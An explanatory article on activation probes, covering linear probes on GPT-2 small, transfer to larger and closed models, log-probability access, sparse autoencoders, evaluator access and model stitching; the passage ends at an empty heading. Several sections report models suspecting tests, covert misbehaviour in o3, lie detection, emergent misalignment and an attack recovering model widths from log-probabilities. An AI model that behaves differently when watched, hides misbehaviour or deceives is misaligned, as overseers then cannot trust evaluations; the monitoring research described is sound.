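# Extending activation probes from GPT-2 to GPT-3, GPT-4 and later models: what transfers and what must be validated again

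## What an activation probe is, and how GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 differ

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a text to estimate whether the text has some property, such as being a favourable film review or a request that is part of a cyberattack. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. The simplest kind, the linear probe, computes a weighted sum of those numbers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind credit the linear probe to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio. Google DeepMind now runs probes on its Gemini models to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks, mostly because probes are cheap. Gemini has to compute its internal numbers anyway, so a probe adds almost nothing to the cost, while asking a second language model of similar ability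 to check every message could double it.

Researchers first tested many probe methods on GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and anyone can download. GPT-3 and GPT-4 came later and are much larger, and OpenAI kept both on its own servers. What a probe is made of and what changed between one model and the next determine how much of what people learn about probes on GPT-2 small also applies to the larger models.

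### From text to activations

GPT models predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token can be a common word, a fragment of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. GPT-2 has a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*.

GPT-2 small first swaps each token for a list of 768 numbers that it learned in training, and adds a second list that encodes the token's position in the text. Twelve layers then work on these lists in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which brings information from earlier tokens into the list for the current one, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's list alone. Neither part overwrites what is there. Each computes 768 new numbers, and the model adds them to the old ones:

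x(after layer ℓ) = x(before layer ℓ) + attention output + feed-forward output

Engineers call this running sum the residual stream. After the twelfth layer, the model predicts the next token by converting the sum at the last token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

An activation is the list of numbers that the model holds for one token after one layer, usually read from the residual stream. The length of the list is the model's width, d. GPT-2 small has d = 768 and twelve layers, so each token can be read at thirteen points, once before the first layer and once after each layer. A 100-token review therefore produces 100 × 13 × 768 numbers, just under a million. Training determines what these numbers represent, and they come without labels. A probe is one way to find out whether the list contains information about something a person cares about.

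Attention in GPT-2 lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, as Hugging Face notes. The activation at the third word of a review therefore cannot depend on the fourth word, and only the activation at the final token can depend on the whole review.

### A sentiment probe on GPT-2 small

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether she can tell from GPT-2 small's activations that a film review is favourable. She collects 2,000 reviews and labels each one 1 for favourable or 0 for unfavourable. She runs every review through the model and saves the activation after layer 8 at the last token. This gives her a table with 2,000 rows and 768 columns, and she no longer needs the language model. She sets aside 400 random rows for the final test. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, splits its data the same way when it compares probes, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.

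The other 1,600 rows go into logistic regression, a statistical method much older than language models. For an activation x the probe computes

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈ + b

w holds one weight for each column and b is a constant, so the probe consists of 769 numbers. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into a probability that the review is favourable. A score of 0 gives a probability of one half.

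With three columns instead of 768, you can do the sum by hand. Take x = (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −0.3. The score is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.2, and p is about 0.77. The penalty is −ln p, or about 0.26, if the review was favourable, and −ln(1 − p), or about 1.46, if it was unfavourable. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b to minimize the total penalty over all 1,600 reviews. Each review changes w by a small multiple of (label − p) times x, so a confident mistake changes w a lot and a confident correct answer barely changes it. The total penalty has no local minima where the procedure could get stuck above the lowest value. Most people also add a small penalty on large weights, and then every run ends at the same w.

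The vector w is a direction in a 768-dimensional space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it, so researchers who fit a good linear probe often report that a model has "a direction" for sentiment or for truth.

Kramár and colleagues follow nearly the same steps with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They save activations of width d at one fixed layer from the middle of the model and fit their probes with 1,000 passes over the training set. Their basic linear probe differs from the sentiment probe in one respect. It scores every token of a text and takes the average:

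score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) + b

where n is the number of tokens and x₁ to xₙ are now whole activations, one for each token. Because the score is a plain weighted sum, averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation. EleutherAI treats both choices, the last token and the average, as ordinary options.

Building a probe on GPT-2 small can take just an afternoon. For a course on the inner workings of language models, Riemenschneider (2024), in *GPT-2 small*, used the first 1,000 sentences (25,533 words) of the English Web Treebank, a collection of web texts in which linguists have marked the grammatical role of each word. Riemenschneider fitted a logistic regression to separate the subjects of sentences from all other words, held back 20% of the data for testing, and repeated this at each of the thirteen places where activations are read. Riemenschneider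 also compared each set of results with a random baseline, since a probe can score well because of the probe itself rather than the model. The sentiment probe uses the same method, with reviews in place of words and the labels favourable and unfavourable in place of grammatical ones.

### Grading the probe

The researcher could now count how many of her 400 held-out reviews the probe classifies correctly. That count depends on the threshold between favourable and unfavourable scores, which she chooses separately from the probe. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

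In a made-up example, a probe gives three favourable reviews scores of 2.1, 0.9 and −0.2, and three unfavourable ones 0.4, −1.0 and −1.7. There are nine ways to pair a favourable review with an unfavourable one, and the probe scores the favourable review higher in eight of them. The exception is the pair scored −0.2 and 0.4. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, here 8/9, or 0.89, and a tie would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probe error, which is sometimes more convenient, is 1 minus the AUROC, here 0.11.

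With a threshold of zero, the probe classifies four of the six reviews correctly. Adding 3 to every score does not change the order of the reviews, so the AUROC is still 0.89. But all six scores are now above zero, so the probe calls every review favourable and gets only three right. The same thing can happen when a probe is used on a new kind of text or a slightly altered model. The ranking survives but the old threshold becomes useless, and the AUROC alone will not show this.

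### Three models, two published blueprints

GPT-2 small is the smallest of the four GPT-2 models. OpenAI first reported that it had 117 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), then corrected the count to 124 million. Both figures are still used for the same model.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, describes eight models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. "GPT-3" on its own usually means the largest.

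| | GPT-2 small | GPT-3 (largest) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 96 | undisclosed |
| Width (d) | 768 | 12,288 | undisclosed |
| Context, in tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 | about 32,000 in the longer version, gpt-4-32k |
| Parameters | 117 million as first reported, 124 million by later count | 175 billion | undisclosed |
| Further training after text prediction | none | none in the original version | yes, with human feedback |
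| Usable in December 2026 | yes, free to download | no | no longer in OpenAI's standard service |

GPT-3 has the same architecture as GPT-2, with one notable change. Its layers alternate between ordinary attention, which can reach back over the whole text, and sparse attention, which covers only a band of nearby tokens. The training data also grew and changed. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on text from millions of webpages, as they describe in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, about 60% of them from a filtered crawl of the web and the rest from books, Wikipedia and an expanded version of GPT-2's own data.

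For someone fitting a probe, the main difference is that each activation is a longer list of numbers. A linear probe on the largest GPT-3 would need 12,288 weights and a constant, compared with 768 weights and a constant on GPT-2 small. There would also be 97 places to read activations instead of 13. Layer 8 of GPT-2 small has no obvious counterpart in a model with 96 layers, so researchers often compare layers by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total. Layer 8 of 12 and layer 64 of 96 both have a relative depth of 0.67. Fitting the probe still takes little memory, since activations for 2,000 reviews at one layer of GPT-3 come to about 25 million numbers, which fit easily on a phone. Running the model takes far more, because its 175 billion parameters fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each.

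Much less is public about GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes it as a Transformer, like GPT-2 and GPT-3, trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the other details of its architecture, the hardware, the computing power and the way it built the dataset, citing competition and safety. People outside OpenAI therefore do not know how many weights a linear probe on GPT-4 would need.

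Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI's engineers accurately predicted its final loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next token, from a curve fitted to models trained with a small fraction of the computing power. This is encouraging for learning about large models from small ones, but loss measures only a model's output. Two models with the same loss can arrange their activations quite differently, and a probe depends on that arrangement.

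GPT-4 also differs in how it was trained. OpenAI trained GPT-2 "simply to predict the next word", using 40 gigabytes of internet text (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Researchers call such a model a base model, and the original GPT-3 is one too. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, as a web page might. GPT-4 went through a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and further training pushes it toward the answers they prefer. The resulting model follows instructions. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after this second stage.

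A base model and the assistant trained from it may get equal exam marks and still give different probe results. The tone of a review so far helps a base model predict the next words, so tracking it is useful. An assistant usually receives the review in a conversation, with a request such as translating it or counting its adjectives, and the text it has to produce next may have no tone. The sentiment may well still be in the activations, but it could be at another layer or token, so researchers would have to check.

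Few people can still study GPT-3 or GPT-4, even through their outputs, though GPT-2's original weights are available from the OpenAI community page on Hugging Face. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 under the name davinci, and its *Deprecations* page gives 4 January 2024 as the model's last day. OpenAI shut down the suggested replacement, davinci-002, on 28 September 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI prepares to send GPT-4 out to pasture* reported that GPT-4 would leave ChatGPT after 30 April 2025 but stay available to developers. Microsoft, which offered GPT-4 through its own cloud, retired it in June 2025. OpenAI shut down the oldest version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026 and the last of the original line, gpt-4-0613, on 23 October 2026. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, warned developers that the substitutes OpenAI recommends may respond differently.

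Some versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will run until 14 January 2027, but these are different models from GPT-4 despite their names. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Neither option would help much with a probe, because these services return text, not activations.

### What "the probe carries over" can mean

Suppose the researcher's sentiment probe does well on GPT-2 small, and a colleague asks whether it carries over to a larger model. The colleague could mean the method for training the probe, the probe's trained weights, or the finding about GPT-2 small.

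The recipe is to label texts, save activations at one layer, fit w and b, and test on held-out texts. It carries over if the same steps produce a good probe on the new model, with new weights fitted from scratch. For example, Kramár and colleagues followed these steps on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their probes detected cyberattack requests about as well as Gemini did when asked to classify the same messages. The recipe needed some changes, though. Their best probes put a small neural network before the weighted sum and replace the plain average over tokens with a more selective way of combining them.

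Reusing the trained weights is much harder, because the 769 numbers fitted on GPT-2 small must work unchanged on another model. On the largest GPT-3, the score cannot be computed, because there are 768 weights for 12,288 numbers. The smallest GPT-3 has 12 layers and a width of 768, the same as GPT-2 small, so the formula would return a score for every review. But OpenAI trained the two models separately, on different mixtures of text, and nothing in that training makes the 412th number in one model play the same role as the 412th number in the other. The AUROC should therefore be somewhere near 0.5, unless somebody first learns a way to translate one model's activations into the other's.

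The finding is what the researcher concluded about the model from the probe. Say she concluded that by two-thirds of the way through GPT-2 small, a single direction separates favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Her colleague might fit a new probe on a larger model and get an AUROC of 0.95, which means the recipe worked, but the finding could still be false there. The separation might appear only in the last few layers, or the new probe might be detecting how famous the film is, which correlates with good reviews in her 2,000 examples. The finding can also hold when the recipe fails. The larger model may have the direction she described, but 1,600 reviews may be too few to locate it among 12,288 columns. Her colleague would then get a poor score and wrongly conclude that the finding was specific to GPT-2.

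## Who can read the activations of closed models

Trying the sentiment recipe on a larger model requires saving that model's activations. This takes a few lines of code with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The recipe can't be used on a closed model, which people can reach only through its developer's service, because customers receive text but no activations.

### What the services return

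Some services also return log-probabilities. A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. A token with a probability of 0.80 has a log-probability of −0.22, and one with a probability of 0.05 has −3.00.

According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, developers can request log-probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position in an answer. No setting returns activations. Whether developers can get log-probabilities depends on the model. OpenAI's newer models usually reason before they answer, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings unless they turn reasoning off. They can do so with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

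Anthropic gives customers no log-probabilities for its Claude models. Programs written for OpenAI's service can call Claude through a compatibility layer, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the two log-probability settings as "Ignored". If a program requests log-probabilities, the answer comes back without them and without an error message.

Google added log-probabilities to Gemini and then dropped them from later models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced the feature on Google's cloud platform in July 2025, telling developers that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". About a year later, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the developer J_Kvt asked on Google's forum why those two models returned no log-probabilities when Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that Google had intended this for all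 the 3.X models.

### Log-odds, a probe with fixed weights

Two log-probabilities are enough to compute one number about a closed model's activations exactly. Suppose the colleague asks a closed model whether a review is favourable and tells it to reply only "true" or "false". After its last layer, the model rescales the running sum for the final token to a standard size. Call the result z, a list of d numbers. The model also stores an output vector u of the same length for each token in its vocabulary. It multiplies z by each output vector and converts the results into probabilities:

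P(token) = e^(z·u) / S

S is the sum of e^(z·u) over the whole vocabulary, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

ln P(token) = z·u − ln S

The colleague cannot work out S from 20 tokens, because it depends on all the others. But S is the same for every token, so it drops out when the colleague subtracts one log-probability from another. With u+ for the output vector of "true" and u− for that of "false",

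ln P(true) − ln P(false) = z·u+ − z·u− = z·(u+ − u−)

The left-hand side is the log-odds. If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.80 and "false" 0.05, the log-odds are ln 0.80 − ln 0.05 ≈ 2.77. The remaining 0.15, spread over other tokens, doesn't affect the log-odds.

The right-hand side has the same form as the sentiment probe's score, a weighted sum of the numbers in one activation, with weights w = u+ − u− and constant b = 0. The researcher found her weights by searching all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small for the direction that best separated her reviews, whereas here the model's training fixed the weights. The colleague can get other fixed directions by choosing other pairs of answer words, but can't try a w of their own. They also can't choose a layer, because the sum uses only the activation from which the model produces its answer.

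Access to activations matters most when a model's answer differs from its internal state. If a film studio instructs its chatbot to praise every film, the log-odds will be favourable even for a very negative review, but a probe at a middle layer might still separate positive reviews from negative ones.

Twenty log-probabilities give 19 independent differences, far fewer than the 12,288 dimensions of the largest GPT-3. The companies limit the number of log-probabilities because a larger set can reveal the model's width. Each product z·u is a weighted sum of the same d numbers, so a table of these products for thousands of tokens and prompts has only d independent columns, and counting them gives the width. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this on ada and babbage, two of the smaller models in OpenAI's GPT-3 line. For less than 20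 dollars, they found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 and recovered the output vectors up to an unknown linear transformation. A linear probe can absorb such a transformation into its weights, so anyone who could read the products for the whole vocabulary could fit any linear probe on the last layer. OpenAI and Google both changed their services after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack.

Where a service returns no log-probabilities, the colleague can ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 90 of 100 answers are "true", the estimated log-odds are ln(90/10), or 2.20, with a standard error of about 0.33. This works badly when the probability of one answer is close to 1. If the model answers "true" with probability 0.999, about nine in ten batches of 100 answers will contain no "false", and the estimate will be infinite. If the model reasons before it answers, each reply also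 follows different reasoning, so the count averages over many activations and no longer estimates a readout from a single z.

### Asking questions in place of reading activations

When a model's activations are unavailable, a classifier can be trained on its answers instead. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a lie detector this way in *How to Catch an AI Liar*. After a model makes a suspect statement, they ask it 48 fixed yes/no questions, many unrelated to the statement. They then fit a logistic regression on the answers, recorded as yes or no, or as log-probabilities where the service returns them. The procedure is the same as for the sentiment probe, but with 48 columns instead of 768.

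*How to Catch an AI Liar* describes a lie detector trained only on GPT-3.5 instructed to lie about factual questions. The detector also detected lies by other companies' models, by models fine-tuned to lie, by models telling users what they wanted to hear, and by a model playing a salesperson. This transfer of trained weights between models is less surprising than it may seem, because the detector's inputs are answers to a fixed list of questions. Each input therefore means the same thing for every model, unlike the dimensions of an activation.

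In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) asked a model follow-up questions about an answer it had just given, then trained a linear classifier on the probabilities of its replies to predict whether the answer was right. On question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, this sometimes beat linear classifiers with access to the model's activations. The same kind of classifier could detect whether a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) had told the model to answer wrongly or put bugs in code, and whether a service was running a different model from the one it advertised.

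Beating an activation probe is a striking result, but it depends on the probe. A probe on thousands of activation columns is easy to overfit with a few thousand labelled examples, while a classifier on a few dozen answers is harder to overfit, so part of the advantage may come from having fewer inputs to fit. The method also has a weakness that activation probes were supposed to avoid, because it relies on the model's output. Training or instructions that shape a model's first answer can shape its next 48 as well. With log-probabilities, the 48 questions take 48 calls for each text. Without them, estimating probabilities by asking each question 100 times takes 4,800 calls.

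### How well an open-weight model stands in for a closed one

Most people outside the companies study an open-weight model instead and hope that their findings also hold for the closed one. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested how far that hope is justified. They compared models by log-odds, which can be computed for both open and closed models. The eleven models were four from Meta's Llama family, four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They had to leave out Claude and GPT-5, which don't give users log-probabilities.

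Their main test was BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions, each paired with a passage to answer from. They ran 3,270 of these questions through every model and recorded the log-odds of "true" against "false", adding up nine spellings of each word. For each of 27,516 sentences, they then reran the prompt without that sentence and recorded the change in log-odds. If removing a sentence lowers the log-odds from 2.77 to 0.50, that sentence contributed 2.27 towards "true".

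For each pair of models they computed r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight line fitted to the other's accounts for. An r² of 1 is perfect agreement. On the answers, the median over all pairs was 0.72. On the effects of deleting sentences it was 0.45, so two models often gave the same answer for different reasons. Between the five open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves and the six that they reached through a service, the medians were 0.67 and 0.40. (Three of those six were large Llamas, which are open-weight but which the researchers called as if they were closed.)

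The 0.45 is well above the 0.175 that Chlenski and colleagues got by shuffling the sentence effects, and well below the 0.91 or more they got by repeating the same measurement. Deleting single words instead of sentences left agreement on answers at 0.72 but cut agreement on causes to 0.17. Across BoolQ and the other benchmarks, agreement on answers was higher than agreement on causes in 360 of 385 comparisons.

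Chlenski and colleagues qualify the main result by noting that two competent models will both give high log-odds to questions whose correct answer is "true" and low log-odds to the rest, which alone produces a high r². Holding the correct answer fixed removes this effect.

| BoolQ questions included | Median r², answers | Median r², effects of deleting a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
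| Correct answer "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The gap nearly disappears in the second and third rows and reverses in the last two. Chlenski and colleagues treat the reversal as a diagnostic, because keeping only the questions that both models got right also narrows the range of log-odds, which lowers r². Still, much of the 0.72 reflects factual knowledge that the two models share. Agreement on causes barely changes when the correct answer is held fixed, because taking the difference in log-odds before and after a deletion already removes any offset between "true" and "false" questions.

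The team also examined attention weights in the five open-weight models, which is the part of the study most relevant to probes. These weights record how much a model draws on each earlier token. Averaged over all layers, they agreed closely across models, with a median r² of 0.90. But one model's attention weights barely predicted how another model's answer would change when a sentence was removed (r² of about 0.002). Models with very similar attention patterns can react quite differently to the same missing sentence.

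Removing a sentence moved the final activation by a similar distance in different models (r² of 0.84), but the distance it moved along the direction that separates "true" from "false" was much less similar across models (r² of 0.20). A linear probe measures activations along one direction, so the second figure is the relevant one for inferring a closed model's probe results from an open model's.

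Chlenski and colleagues tested how well Qwen 2.5-14B, the best of their open stand-ins for GPT-4o, identified the sentence in a passage that most affected GPT-4o's answer. On the third of questions where one sentence gave the strongest support to the answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question. On the other two-thirds, it was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its own answer did not indicate which group a question belonged to.

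The study shows that when two models give the same answers, this is weak evidence that they work the same way inside. A sentiment probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on Qwen therefore tells us something about Qwen, but not necessarily about a closed model that gives the same answers. The study includes no activation probe on a closed model, because nobody at Meta could fit one, and it covers only tasks with a short list of possible answers. Its method of deleting sentences also produces some odd texts that the models would seldom receive otherwise. OpenAI is about to retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so it will soon be impossible to repeat the study on the same OpenAI models.

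### One method on GPT-2 small and GPT-4

Developers can read the activations of their own models and sometimes publish what they find. The closest thing to a published comparison of GPT-2 and GPT-4 is *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI. They applied the same method to both models and used small probes as part of the scoring.

The method differs from the sentiment probe in that it needs no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Given an activation x, it computes

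f = TopK(W(x − c))

x̂ = Df + c

The matrix W turns the activation's d numbers into a much longer list, with one number per latent. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The matrix D and the constant vector c are then used to rebuild the activation from the numbers that remain. Training adjusts W, D and c to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to the activation x. Because only k latents can be active at once, each tends to specialise, and people can often tell what a latent responds to by reading the texts that activate it.

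Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 8 (counting from zero), three-quarters of the way through the model, and on GPT-4 five-sixths of the way through. The largest GPT-4 autoencoder had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens. In earlier large-scale attempts, most latents, sometimes as many as 90%, ended up never activating on any text. Gao and colleagues reduced this to 7% by changing the starting values and the training objective.

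To see whether the autoencoders had found anything recognisable, they collected 61 yes/no classification tasks, such as telling favourable from unfavourable texts or identifying a language. For each task they fitted a logistic regression on every latent by itself, which means a probe with one weight and one constant, and kept the best:

score = w·fᵢ + b

If a single latent among millions separates favourable from unfavourable texts, the autoencoder has learned a sentiment feature without sentiment labels. On GPT-2 small, probes that read a single latent did clearly better than probes that read a single column of the activation. The score rose and then fell as more latents could be active at once. Latents also beat raw columns on GPT-4, where the score improved as the autoencoder trained.

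The method carried over to GPT-4, with new autoencoders trained from scratch for each model. But when the OpenAI team replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The 16 million latents therefore missed information that was important to GPT-4, and that information might include properties a probe could find in the original activations. Gao and colleagues also noted that their 61 tasks depend on assumptions about which features a model ought to have. They published their code and the autoencoders for GPT-2 small, but for GPT-4 they released only a viewer showing examples of what some latents respond to, so outsiders can repeat only the GPT-2 part of the work.

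OpenAI has used sparse autoencoders on a later model, GPT-4o. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared the model's latents before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. They found a latent associated with toxic characters whose activity predicted whether a fine-tuned model would misbehave. Google DeepMind had less success with sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, used labelled examples to train probes that detect harmful requests to an open-weight Gemma model. Probes restricted to a few latents were less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of request than an ordinary linear probe on the whole activation, and the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

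Companies also run ordinary probes on their closed models, as Google does on Gemini to catch cyberattack requests. Anthropic has used them to check whether a model suspects it is being tested. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Anthropic examined its Mythos Preview model with probes fitted on contrasting sets of prompts and with a tool that puts activations into words. Anthropic found signs of unspoken suspicion 6.5% of the time, while the model mentioned suspicion in its written reasoning 0.8% of the time. There is no record of when Mythos Preview really did suspect a test, so the 6.5% depends on how the probes were fitted and where Anthropic set the threshold, neither of which outsiders can check.

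### Access for outside evaluators

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wants outside evaluators to be able to read the activations of closed models. Several AI companies let it and similar organisations test models before release, mostly by sending prompts and reading replies. Apollo argues that a model able to recognise a test may behave better during it, which makes replies poor evidence. In work with OpenAI on the o3 model, Apollo found that removing o3's reasoning about whether it was being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. That experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary customers cannot do.

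The organisation asks for access including the raw reasoning, the ability to fine-tune, and intermediate activations by default whenever evaluators can reasonably suspect that a model recognises tests or is underperforming on purpose. If a company's own staff used activations to evaluate a model, the organisation also wants outside evaluators to get equivalent access unless the company can show that they don't need it. Outside evaluators could then try to replicate a probe result like the one for Mythos Preview.

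*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three kinds. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities or some activations. White-box access covers everything, including the ability to fine-tune. The paper matches these to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Under its interpretation, black-box access meets the code's standard of "best practice", grey-box access meets "the state of the art", and white-box access counts as "more innovative". Apollo Research would put intermediate activations firmly within the state of the art. The disagreement matters because a company can more easily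 decline something that its regulator regards as an innovation.

Charnock and colleagues set out the main reasons companies limit outside access. Trade secrets could leak, as the recovery of model widths from log-probabilities showed. An evaluator who learns how a company's safety filters work could help someone get around them, and one given a model without safeguards could misuse it. Evaluators often work for several competing companies and may accidentally pass knowledge between them. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Evaluation periods are already short. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

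Most of these objections are weaker against probes than against white-box access in general. A probe needs activations from one or two layers on texts the evaluator supplies, but not the model's parameters. Charnock and colleagues describe structured access, in which the company keeps the model and the evaluator runs approved tools on it through an interface. An evaluator could send labelled texts and training code and get back only the AUROC, while the activations stay with the company. Contracts, temporary accounts and logs of every operation would address much of the remaining concern, as they do for auditors in other industries. Secure enclaves, which are isolated hardware where two parties can compute on data without showing it to each other, could go further, though current ones need everyone online at the same time and handle very large computations poorly.

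The leak is a more serious concern if the evaluator gets the raw activations. The length of each activation vector is the model's width, which OpenAI has refused to publish for GPT-4, and a large enough collection of activations would help someone train an imitation of the model. A service that returned only probe scores would avoid both problems, but it would make errors in the data harder for the evaluator to notice.

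### Open weights and hosted models

Outside researchers work with models whose weights companies release. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger has 36 layers and the smaller 24, and both have a width of 2,880, so a linear probe on either has 2,881 parameters. Unlike GPT-2, they follow instructions and reason before answering. They are the closest substitute outsiders have for OpenAI's modern closed models, but the results of Chlenski and colleagues are a reason to be careful about extending findings from gpt-oss to GPT-6.

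Google has done more to support probing. Alongside its open-weight Gemma 2 models, it published Gemma Scope, a large collection of trained sparse autoencoders covering every layer of the two smaller models. Researchers can use them to compare a probe trained on labelled data with a method that needs no labels, without paying to train the autoencoders.

Even when a model's weights are free, its size can make it hard to run. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, wider than the largest GPT-3. At two bytes each, its 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes, and few university departments have the hardware to run it. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that runs such models for researchers. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded US project, keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared machines.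 A researcher writes a short program on a laptop that names the layer and token she wants, and the service runs the model and returns only those activations. For one token from each of the 2,000 film reviews, one layer of Llama 3.1 405B would give about 33 million numbers, a file of some 66 megabytes.

NDIF can give researchers access to Llama's activations because Meta published the weights. Doing the same for a closed model would require its developer's agreement. This restriction also applies to stitches, which are learned maps from one model's activations to another's, because fitting one requires activations from both models on the same texts. Outsiders can fit a stitch from GPT-2 small to Llama, but only OpenAI could fit one from GPT-2 small to GPT-4.

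## Whether a trained probe can be moved between models

Even if the colleague can read a larger model's activations, the researcher's 769 trained numbers can be reused only if those activations have the same width as the ones the probe was trained on. Equal width does not guarantee that the probe will work. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved probes unchanged between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and the probes did no better than guessing.

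If we swap columns 1 and 2 in every final activation z of a model, and swap the same two numbers in every output vector u, every product z·u stays the same, so the model gives exactly the same answers. But a probe trained before the swap now applies two of its weights to the wrong columns. Any invertible matrix A can replace the swap, because z·u doesn't change if z becomes Az and u becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀu.

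Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved the converse. If two models of equal width give every token the same score on every input, a matrix of this kind must relate their final activations, provided the activations and output vectors span all d dimensions. A model's behaviour therefore fixes its last-layer activations only up to a change of coordinates. The theorem gives some hope of moving probes, since a matrix could translate one model's coordinates into the other's. But it covers only the final layer and models with identical outputs, and the outputs of GPT-2 and GPT-3 differ greatly.

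A probe can sometimes be moved unchanged between models when one descends from the other. *Distillation* trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, often starting from an existing base model's weights, so the distilled model can inherit the base model's activation coordinates. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) took safety probes from base models with widths of 3,584 to 5,120 and applied them unchanged to distilled successors at the same layer. The probes still worked, although the safety direction had rotated. GPT-3 does not descend from GPT-2 in this way, so moving a probe between them requires a mapping between their activation spaces.

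### Fitting a stitch

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned such translations between models of the same family. One pair was GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and a width of 1,024.

They chose a layer in the small model, then searched the larger model for the layer whose activations correlated best with it. For GPT-2, this paired the activations after six of the small model's 12 layers (relative depth 0.50) with those after ten of the medium model's 24 (0.42).

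Next they ran both models on the same 180,000 samples of web text, each up to 512 tokens long. The two models split text into the same tokens, so every token gives a pair of activations, s from the small model and h from the larger one. Chen and colleagues then fitted two affine maps, one in each direction:

up(s) = sQ + q

down(h) = hP + b

Activations are rows here, so P has 1,024 rows and 768 columns. Training adjusts both maps together to minimize

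|up(s) − h|² + |down(h) − s|² + α|down(up(s)) − s|² + α|up(down(h)) − h|²

averaged over tokens. The first two terms are ordinary squared error. The last two penalize the maps when a trip up and back, or down and back, fails to return the original activation. With the penalty, the maps come close to being inverses of each other. They can't be exact inverses, because going down from 1,024 numbers to 768 must lose at least 256 dimensions. Chen and colleagues tried several values of α and settled on 1. No part of the fitting uses labels.

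### The moved probe

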